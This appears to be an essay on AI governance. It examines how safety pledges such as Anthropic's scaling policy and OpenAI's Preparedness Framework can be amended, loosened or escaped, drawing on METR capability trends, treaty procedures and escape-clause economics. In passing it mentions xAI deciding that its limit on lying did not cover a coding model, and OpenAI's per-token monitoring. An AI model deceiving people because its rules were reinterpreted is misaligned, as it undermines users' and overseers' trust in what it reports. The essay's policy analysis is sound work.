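Requiring outside consent would make it harder for developers to weaken their commitments, but it would also slow good changes. Defenders of unilateral revision say that AI moves too fast for outside consent. Anthropic gave the speed of AI development as one reason for its February rewrite, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Critics answer that a fixed commitment is meant to cause delay, since a developer is most tempted to drop a safeguard when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

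*Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018), a law review article, suggests that a constitution should be somewhat difficult to amend, while statutes on fiscal and monetary policy should be easy to change as the economy changes. By analogy, a pledge to hold back dangerous models should change slowly, while a test score should change quickly. How slowly the pledge should change depends on how long the procedures take and how much AI changes in the meantime.

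### Procedures measured in doublings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary of METR's January 2026 update. METR's earlier set of tasks gave an estimate of 165 days for the same period. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

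Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the top of its confidence interval was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The table uses a doubling time of 131 days as the main estimate and seven months as a slower alternative. The number of doublings is the elapsed time divided by the doubling time.

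| Change | Start and effect | Months | Doublings at 131 days | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 3.1 | After 24 February 2026; 2 April 2026 | At most 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average gap between Anthropic's versions | September 2023 to July 2026, eight revisions | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025; July 2026 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment on HCFCs | March 2007; May 2008 | 14 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
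| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change on Novichok agents | October 2018; June 2020 | 20 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Shipping security rules, by tacit acceptance | November 2001; July 2004 | 31 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, by ratification | Spring 2009; January 2019 | About 115 | 27 | 16 |

Anthropic does not publish the dates when changes are proposed, so the time between versions is only a rough guide to how quickly it makes them. For version 3.1, however, Anthropic says it made the two main changes after readers of version 3.0 pointed out unclear wording, so those changes took at most 37 days from complaint to new text.

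In the eight months that the Omnibus took, the time horizon would nearly quadruple at the faster rate and slightly more than double at the slower one. In the twenty months that the chemical weapons change took, it would grow about 24-fold at the faster rate and sevenfold at the slower one. The Kigali Amendment, which restricts a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, took a decade, which is too long to extrapolate the trend over. Negotiation took up most of that decade, but the last stage, from adoption to entry into force, still took 26 months. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

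These figures may understate the problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. If growth in time horizons also sped up by 1.9 times, which the benchmark scores don't establish, time horizons would double every 69 days and would have doubled 3.6 times in the time the Omnibus took. Kinniment, Shetty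 and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a later work by METR staff, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

Much of the delay in the treaty rows comes from fixed waiting periods. Even if no country objects, a change to the chemical weapons annexes goes through a 90-day objection window and then a 180-day wait, which together take about two doublings. Governments wrote the shipping security rules in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still allowed a year and a half between adopting the rules and putting them into effect so that ports and shipowners could prepare. An AI treaty could shorten these periods for changes that only a few developers have to carry out.

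### What becomes outdated

Only rules tied to a level of capability or computing power go out of date as the time horizon doubles. A rule that outside reviewers must see an unredacted report, by contrast, works equally well whether models can do two-hour or two-week tasks.

Suppose a treaty requires strict security for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours, the best models are at two hours, and new evidence shows that the threshold should be four. The best models would pass eight hours after two doublings, which would take about 8.6 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. A procedure as fast as the Omnibus would lower the threshold just before that. One as slow as the chemical weapons change would lower it only afterward, too late to cover the months when the best models were between four and eight hours.

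Both sides could cite Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in their favor. In April 2026 the company clarified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the April change had taken as long as the Omnibus, counting from the release of version 3.0 on 24 February, it would have arrived around 1 November, just over a week before the filing.

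Until then, the old wording would have left open the broader reading, under which Anthropic's additional duties begin sooner. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, but even a true doubling of productivity would have satisfied the broader reading. People who think that reading was a drafting error would say the procedure was too slow, while those who suspect developers of narrowing their own thresholds would say the delay had worked.

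### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Under an asymmetric rule, one actor can tighten a commitment immediately, but loosening it requires a waiting period or outside consent. Loosening is harder because removing a safeguard too early may allow irreversible harm, while an unnecessary safeguard wastes money until someone removes it.

The asymmetric rule also answers much of the complaint about speed, because a developer that discovers a new danger needs no one's permission to respond. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The rule would not have delayed that decision.

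Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least six of ten laboratory tasks. On 1 March the developer finds that models completing only four can help a novice, and it lowers the threshold to four that same day. On 1 June, after a better trial, it concludes that the March result was a fluke and publishes a proposal to return to six, along with the evidence. The change takes effect on 30 August unless an outside reviewer objects. A model released in July that completes five tasks still needs the safeguards.

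The 90 days amount to about 0.7 of a doubling at the faster rate. Whether they are worth it depends on four quantities. Let *C* be the cost of waiting, *p* the probability that the loosening is a mistake, *q* the probability that a reviewer catches the mistake in time, and *H* the harm it would cause. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, waiting is justified only when the harm would be more than 20 times the cost of the delay. A delay that costs $5 million is therefore justified before changing a safeguard against harms above $100 million, which includes any safeguard against a catastrophe, but not before changing the layout of a report. A waiting period without a competent reviewer is hard to justify because *q* would be close to zero.

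The main drawback is that developers may hesitate to adopt safeguards they cannot easily drop. OpenAI's monitoring of every token added about 20% to its computing costs in 2026. If removing it had required outside consent, OpenAI might have started with something cheaper. One solution is to apply the rule only to commitments in the framework and leave developers free to end precautions that go beyond it. Anthropic would probably be free to end its release pause, because its policy doesn't appear to require one. But developers would then have a reason to keep their best safeguards out of the framework.

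### Changes that tighten and loosen at once

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy tightens one rule and loosens another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, though its previous report had already met this standard. It used to share the fully unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance, but may now limit it to as few as 200 employees. Because these are separate clauses, a procedure that delays only loosening could let the first change take effect immediately and make the second wait. If the procedure didn't separate them, a developer could speed up any loosening by attaching a small improvement to it.

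The clause on employees is harder to classify, even on its own. Anthropic explains that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter internal limits as the company grows, and having fewer readers does reduce the number of potential leaks. But the policy also relies on employees who see the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out something important. Limiting who sees the full report therefore improves security and reduces scrutiny, and rewording the clause can't separate the two effects.

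A cautious rule would treat a change as a loosening if it reduces any protection, unless an outside body agrees that the exchange is worthwhile. That would send many sensible changes through the slow procedure. When a new test replaces an old one, it is easier to apply both during the waiting period. If the old test flags models A and B and the new one flags B and C, all three get the extra safeguards for 90 days. After that, A can lose them. This works for most tests and numerical limits, but not when two protections conflict, as secrecy and scrutiny do.

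### Emergency powers and expiry dates

An asymmetric rule works best when an actor is tightening its own commitment. An actor that wants to lower a limit that binds everyone normally needs the others to agree, and judging by the table, this takes too long in an emergency. Drafters can therefore authorize one official to act first and seek approval later.

American drug law grants such a power. Chemists can evade a ban by slightly altering a banned molecule, so the Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a substance, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises this power, gave notice of a ban on fentanyl-related substances as a class on 29 December 2017 and imposed it on 6 February 2018. That took 39 days, about as long as Anthropic's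 version 3.1 took, so public authorities are not necessarily slower than companies when the law lets them act quickly.

Congress took much longer to make the ban permanent, extending it several times before doing so in July 2025. The two draft treaties on superintelligence allow an emergency limit to last 30 days. That may be enough for a small council that can meet at short notice. But if the permanent change had to go through any of the treaty procedures in the table, the limit would lapse more than a year before its replacement arrived. An emergency measure should last at least as long as the ordinary procedure usually takes.

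The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. In 1994, the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Congress did not renew the ban, so it ended on 13 September 2004 without a vote to repeal it. Its opponents only had to prevent a renewal. An AI safeguard with an expiry date would have the same weakness, and the developer might not need to lobby hard to let it lapse.

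An expiry date on a waiver or a loosening has the opposite effect, because the protection returns if nobody acts. For example, a regulator could let a developer skip a slow laboratory trial for one year. The requirement would then return unless the developer showed that the other tests had worked. For safeguards themselves, a compulsory review date is usually safer than an expiry date, because the rule stays in force while people reconsider it.

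### Whether difficult procedures actually slow change

All this assumes that a harder procedure leads to fewer changes. Research on national constitutions gives some reason to doubt this. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, was a better predictor of how often its constitution changed than its amendment rule was. They measured this culture indirectly, by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

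A serious problem with that measure is that it can confuse the effect of an amendment rule with a culture's hostility to amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that American culture is extremely hostile to amendment by that measure, because the country never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, and in the 1780s Rhode Island alone blocked a proposal to let Congress tax imports. The lack of amendments may therefore reflect the rule at least as much as the culture. The same confusion can arise in any country that carries an old amendment rule into its new constitution.

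*Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found fewer amendments under rigid rules and four, including Ginsburg and Melton's, that found no effect. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, tried to measure culture more directly, using international scores for national attitudes. Across up to 128 constitutional episodes from 54 countries, they found more amendments in individualistic and long-term-oriented societies and fewer in those that avoid uncertainty.

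Some of this probably carries over to AI. Anthropic's rule for changing its framework has stayed almost the same since 2023, yet the gap between versions has ranged from 27 days to 13 months. Something other than the rule must explain that difference, such as the pace of research or management's attitude to revision. A company that expects to revise its framework regularly may keep doing so even if it has to persuade a board of trustees each time.

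The research is less useful for choosing between a developer's board and a treaty, because most of the constitutions studied require a special majority, a referendum or several votes, and so vary much less than the procedures in the table. An amendment rate also doesn't show whether the changes were good, or whether they strengthened or weakened anyone's protection. A rule that blocked only the two or three worst reductions in protection in a decade would barely change the rate, but it would achieve most of what its supporters wanted.

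When a commitment is difficult to amend, a developer can also reinterpret it instead, as xAI did when it decided that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model. A waiting period would therefore have to apply to any new interpretation that loosens a commitment, and the developer would have to publish its interpretations so that others knew the period had begun.

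## Whether a commitment can hold when rivals do not keep it

A waiting period delays a developer that wants to loosen a commitment but doesn't remove its reason for doing so, which is often that a rival never made the commitment or no longer keeps it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company's September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

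### Why a good promise becomes tempting to break

Economists call part of this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens. For example, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain should announce that it will never build levees there, because people who believe this will live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. People foresee this, so they build anyway and get their levees.

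The government in this example can have good motives and still face this problem. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

A safety pledge can work in a similar way. The developer gets much of the benefit early, when recruits, customers and regulators believe the pledge. The burden comes later, when the developer has a dangerous model ready to sell and the pledge requires it to wait. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change. For instance, they suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that took effect only after two years.

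The parallel isn't exact, because AI developers also learn things they could not have foreseen, such as what a rival has just released. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer that revises its pledge is responding to new information, regretting a promise whose benefits it has already received, or both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Revising a pledge does a developer 10 units of harm through lost trust. Keeping it does 4 units of harm in the first year, and that harm doubles every year as less careful rivals gain ground. Each year the developer chooses whichever option harms it less.

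| Year | Cost of keeping the pledge | If revision costs 10 | If revision costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 1 | 8 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 2 | 16 | Drops it | Keeps it |
| 3 | 32 | Already dropped | Drops it |

In the right-hand column, a rule requiring outside consent raises the cost of revision to 20, because the developer has to persuade a sceptical body and argue its case in public. The pledge then lasts one year longer.

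Keeping the pledge costs 4 × 2ᵗ in year *t*, and the developer drops it in the first year when that exceeds *R*, the cost of revising it. Doubling *R* therefore extends the pledge by only one year. For the pledge to last through year nine, revision would have to cost at least 2,048, about 200 times the original 10.

The developer in the example looks only one year ahead. If it foresaw the rising costs, it would see that holding out until year two costs 22 in total (4 + 8 + 10), while dropping the pledge at once costs 10. It would then drop the pledge at once, or never make it, unless two more years of being trusted were worth at least 12. Recruits can work this out too, and someone who plans to stay for five years should not rely much on a pledge that will last two. This gives the developer a reason to want a rule that it needs outside consent to drop the pledge, since people are more likely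 to believe a promise that it can't easily drop.

The example also leaves out effects on the public. Suppose the pledge requires a laboratory trial that turns out to measure nothing useful. Dropping the trial in year two is the right decision, and the higher cost of revision makes the developer waste 16 on another year of trials. But if the trial is the only thing keeping a dangerous model off the market, the extra year could be worth far more than 16. The developer's costs are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to judge whether it should break the pledge. A competent outside body would make revision easy in the first case and very hard in the second, but the example sets the cost of revision at 20 in both.

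Mowshowitz argues that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons must still accept the consequences, and he is probably right. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but that people should still hold it accountable. If companies with good reasons faced no consequences, every developer would claim to have good reasons, and the next pledge would be less useful to everyone.

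### Escape clauses that cost something to use

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that governments can cooperate more if their agreement lets each temporarily suspend its obligations, provided it accepts a penalty. World trade rules have long worked roughly this way. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could suspend a tariff cut when a surge of imports seriously injured one of its industries, but the exporting countries could then withdraw concessions of similar value.

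The loss from suspending a pledge has to fall within a certain range. Suppose a developer loses 4 by keeping the pledge in an ordinary year, 16 by keeping it in a bad year, and 10 by dropping it for good. If the loss from a one-year suspension is 6, the developer keeps the pledge in ordinary years, suspends it in bad ones and returns to it afterward. If the loss is 3, the developer suspends the pledge every year. If it is 12, the developer never uses the suspension clause and drops the pledge in the first bad year.

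Rosendorff and Milner's argument depends on several conditions. The parties must be unsure, when they sign, how much pressure they will face later. They must be able to see when a party uses the clause and whether that party pays for using it. They must also value future cooperation enough to pay rather than cheat. Most importantly for AI, the pressure must come and go. If the cost of keeping the pledge doubles every year, as in the table, the developer suspends the pledge in year one and again in year two. By then it has paid 12, more than a permanent revision would have cost.

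### Planned renegotiation

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos studies a different solution, in which the parties make an agreement for a limited time and renegotiate it once they have seen how it works. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 governments did not know how its benefits and burdens would fall on different countries, including those with civil nuclear industries. They gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

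A fixed term followed by renegotiation suits parties that are very uncertain about who will gain from an agreement and expect to find out from experience. Renegotiating must also be less burdensome than living with bad terms. A fixed term is less useful when unrelated events obscure the agreement's effects, because the parties then learn little.

AI meets some of these conditions. Developers are unsure which thresholds matter, they learn quickly, and a handful of them could meet every year at little expense. But it is harder to learn whether a safeguard works, because if two years pass without a catastrophe, the parties may not be able to tell whether the limit prevented one or the models were harmless anyway.

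The date of a renegotiation also matters. In the worked example, the developer still prefers to keep the pledge in year one, because it would lose 8 by keeping it and 10 by dropping it. By year two it would rather leave, and the other parties have much less to bargain with.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI put an escape clause into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the extra risk that one developer adds to what others are already causing. The clause applies if another developer creates or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

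- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. Fortune reported at the time that the clause about rivals drew criticism.

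OpenAI judges every condition itself, through the same management-led process it uses for other decisions about safeguards. Outsiders could examine the information OpenAI shares, but probably only after it had made the change. Confirming the conditions rigorously may be difficult, since Altman and Brockman say they don't know what standards their rivals apply.

The clause is less burdensome to use than a trade safeguard. Public acknowledgement would be embarrassing, but OpenAI would not have to compensate anyone, and the clause does not require it to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

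The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the first reckless developer creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If ten others loosen their safeguards and each adds half a percentage point, each can call its share small, but together they double the risk. Each may also lower its safeguards to just above the reckless developer's, so the least careful company effectively sets the standard for the rest.

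OpenAI does not appear to have announced using the clause. Public acknowledgement is one of the conditions for using it, so OpenAI has either never used it or broken its own rule, and the first is much more likely. Its known changes in 2026 mostly made its safeguards stricter.

But rivals' conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a release look more acceptable, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge this publicly.

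It is not known whether the clause will survive the rewrite announced in August 2026. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level in September. OpenAI had apparently published no replacement by late November, so the clause probably remains in force.

OpenAI's exception for rivals' actions may matter less than it did in 2025. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, its newer document covering legal duties, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". That rule has no such exception, and California can penalize OpenAI for breaking it. But OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable, and it could argue that a model adds little to a danger that already exists.

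### Similar clauses at other developers

Several other frameworks have made safeguards depend on competitors.

| Framework | What allows weaker safeguards | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival that passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate |
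| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival with a "high" or "critical" system that lacks comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar protocols | Nothing specific |

Meta's 2025 framework could allow a rival's release to weaken Meta's commitments even without an explicit escape clause. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own no longer met that test.

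Anthropic's 2023 clause was the hardest of these to use and the only one that involved outsiders before the decision. The 2024 clause was easier to trigger, but using it committed Anthropic to lobbying for regulation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied instead on a promise to delay that applies when it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund think that keeping the old pledge and then invoking the 2024 clause would have been worse than dropping the pledge openly. The clause assumed that Anthropic would add little risk, so the company would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. The same objection applies to OpenAI's clause and to any other escape clause whose user decides whether its conditions are met. Having an outside judge decide would remove much of the problem, as would a penalty for using the clause that applied whatever the developer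 claimed about the risk. Governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model face such a penalty, so they don't have to prove how much pressure they are under.

### Withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

If a party can't get the others to agree to an amendment, it may be able to leave. What it would lose by leaving therefore limits what any amendment rule can achieve. In the worked example, requiring outside consent raises the loss from revision to 20. If the developer would lose 14 by leaving the whole arrangement, it leaves in year two, when keeping the pledge would mean a loss of 16. The consent rule then doesn't make the pledge last any longer, and the developer abandons its other promises as well.

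The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to limit defenses against long-range missiles. Each feared that the other might be tempted to strike first if it could block a counterattack. Amendments required both governments' agreement, and in 1974 they agreed to cut the permitted defense sites from two each to one.

Loosening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was harder. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret it as allowing the development and testing of defenses based on new technologies. The Senate resisted, and the Clinton administration later returned to the narrower reading. By the late 1990s the United States wanted a national missile defense against countries such as North Korea and asked Russia to agree to changes, but Russia refused.

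The treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". OpenAI's clause similarly leaves the judgment to OpenAI. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

The immediate consequences were fairly minor. Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. But the two governments had signed another agreement to reduce their nuclear arsenals only weeks earlier.

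Russia's veto probably helped the treaty last as long as it did, though it did not save it. For almost thirty years, an American president who wanted broader defenses had to persuade Moscow, interpret the text loosely or openly withdraw. The notice period also gave Russia and Congress six months to respond to a withdrawal.

### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build AI agents that follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If these agents did much of a state's work in fields such as logistics, intelligence and military operations, the state would find it harder to break the treaty. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work.

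The proposal addresses three problems with AI treaties. Inspectors may have to look so closely at a country's systems that they learn its secrets. Countries that lead in AI may promise to share the benefits and later refuse. Governments or the agents may also exploit loopholes. The article considers having the agents interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or setting up special courts or arbitrators for disputes. Either way, an official could not free an agent from the treaty by adopting a convenient new reading, like the one the Reagan administration tried to adopt in 1985. The proposal assumes that states can build such agents and show one another that they work, and according to the article, technical obstacles remain.

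The agents would follow a stable, certified text that the states have agreed on. This would stop one state from quietly loosening the rules for its own agents, but it would complicate legitimate changes. Suppose the parties cut a training limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations. Agents that still had the old text would keep allowing runs that now violated the treaty. Someone would have to certify the new version and check that every state had installed it, and whoever did this would hold real power over revisions.

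A state that lawfully withdraws from the treaty is free of it once the notice period ends, so its agents should presumably stop applying the text on that day. Letting the state switch off the restriction earlier would allow it to cheat during the notice period, while keeping the restriction on afterwards would hold the state to more than it had agreed to. In practice, a government that controls the computers could probably replace the agents, so the design would do more to prevent secret violations than to prevent open withdrawal.

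### When outside consent lengthens a commitment

Requiring outside consent for changes makes a commitment last longer when leaving the commitment is harder than asking for consent. A developer can't escape California's law without giving up its business there. It also can't resign from its own charter, although whoever can amend the charter may be able to release it. A developer that leaves a voluntary pledge like the one in Seoul faces little beyond bad publicity. If an outside body could veto changes to that pledge, a developer that was refused a change would probably leave.

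The best design also depends on the kind of pressure. An escape clause with a substantial penalty suits a bad year, and planned renegotiation suits terms that nobody yet knows how to set. Neither will preserve a commitment for long if the cost of keeping it continues to double because rivals ignore it. In the worked example, doubling the cost of revision makes the pledge last one more year, and so does halving the cost of keeping it. But if rivals had to follow the same rule and the cost of keeping the pledge stayed at 4, the developer would keep it indefinitely, even if revising it cost only 10 and needed nobody's consent.

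When rivals are not bound by a pledge, whether a developer keeps it depends largely on how the outside body responds to requests for changes. Suppose again that leaving costs 14, and that in year two the developer asks for a change that would cut the cost of keeping the pledge from 16 to 8. The developer will leave if the body refuses, but if the body agrees, the developer will stay for at least another year and its other promises will remain in force. The body should still refuse if the change would remove the most important protection. It also has to judge whether the developer would really leave, because a developer that could always get its way by threatening to leave would in effect be revising the pledge alone.
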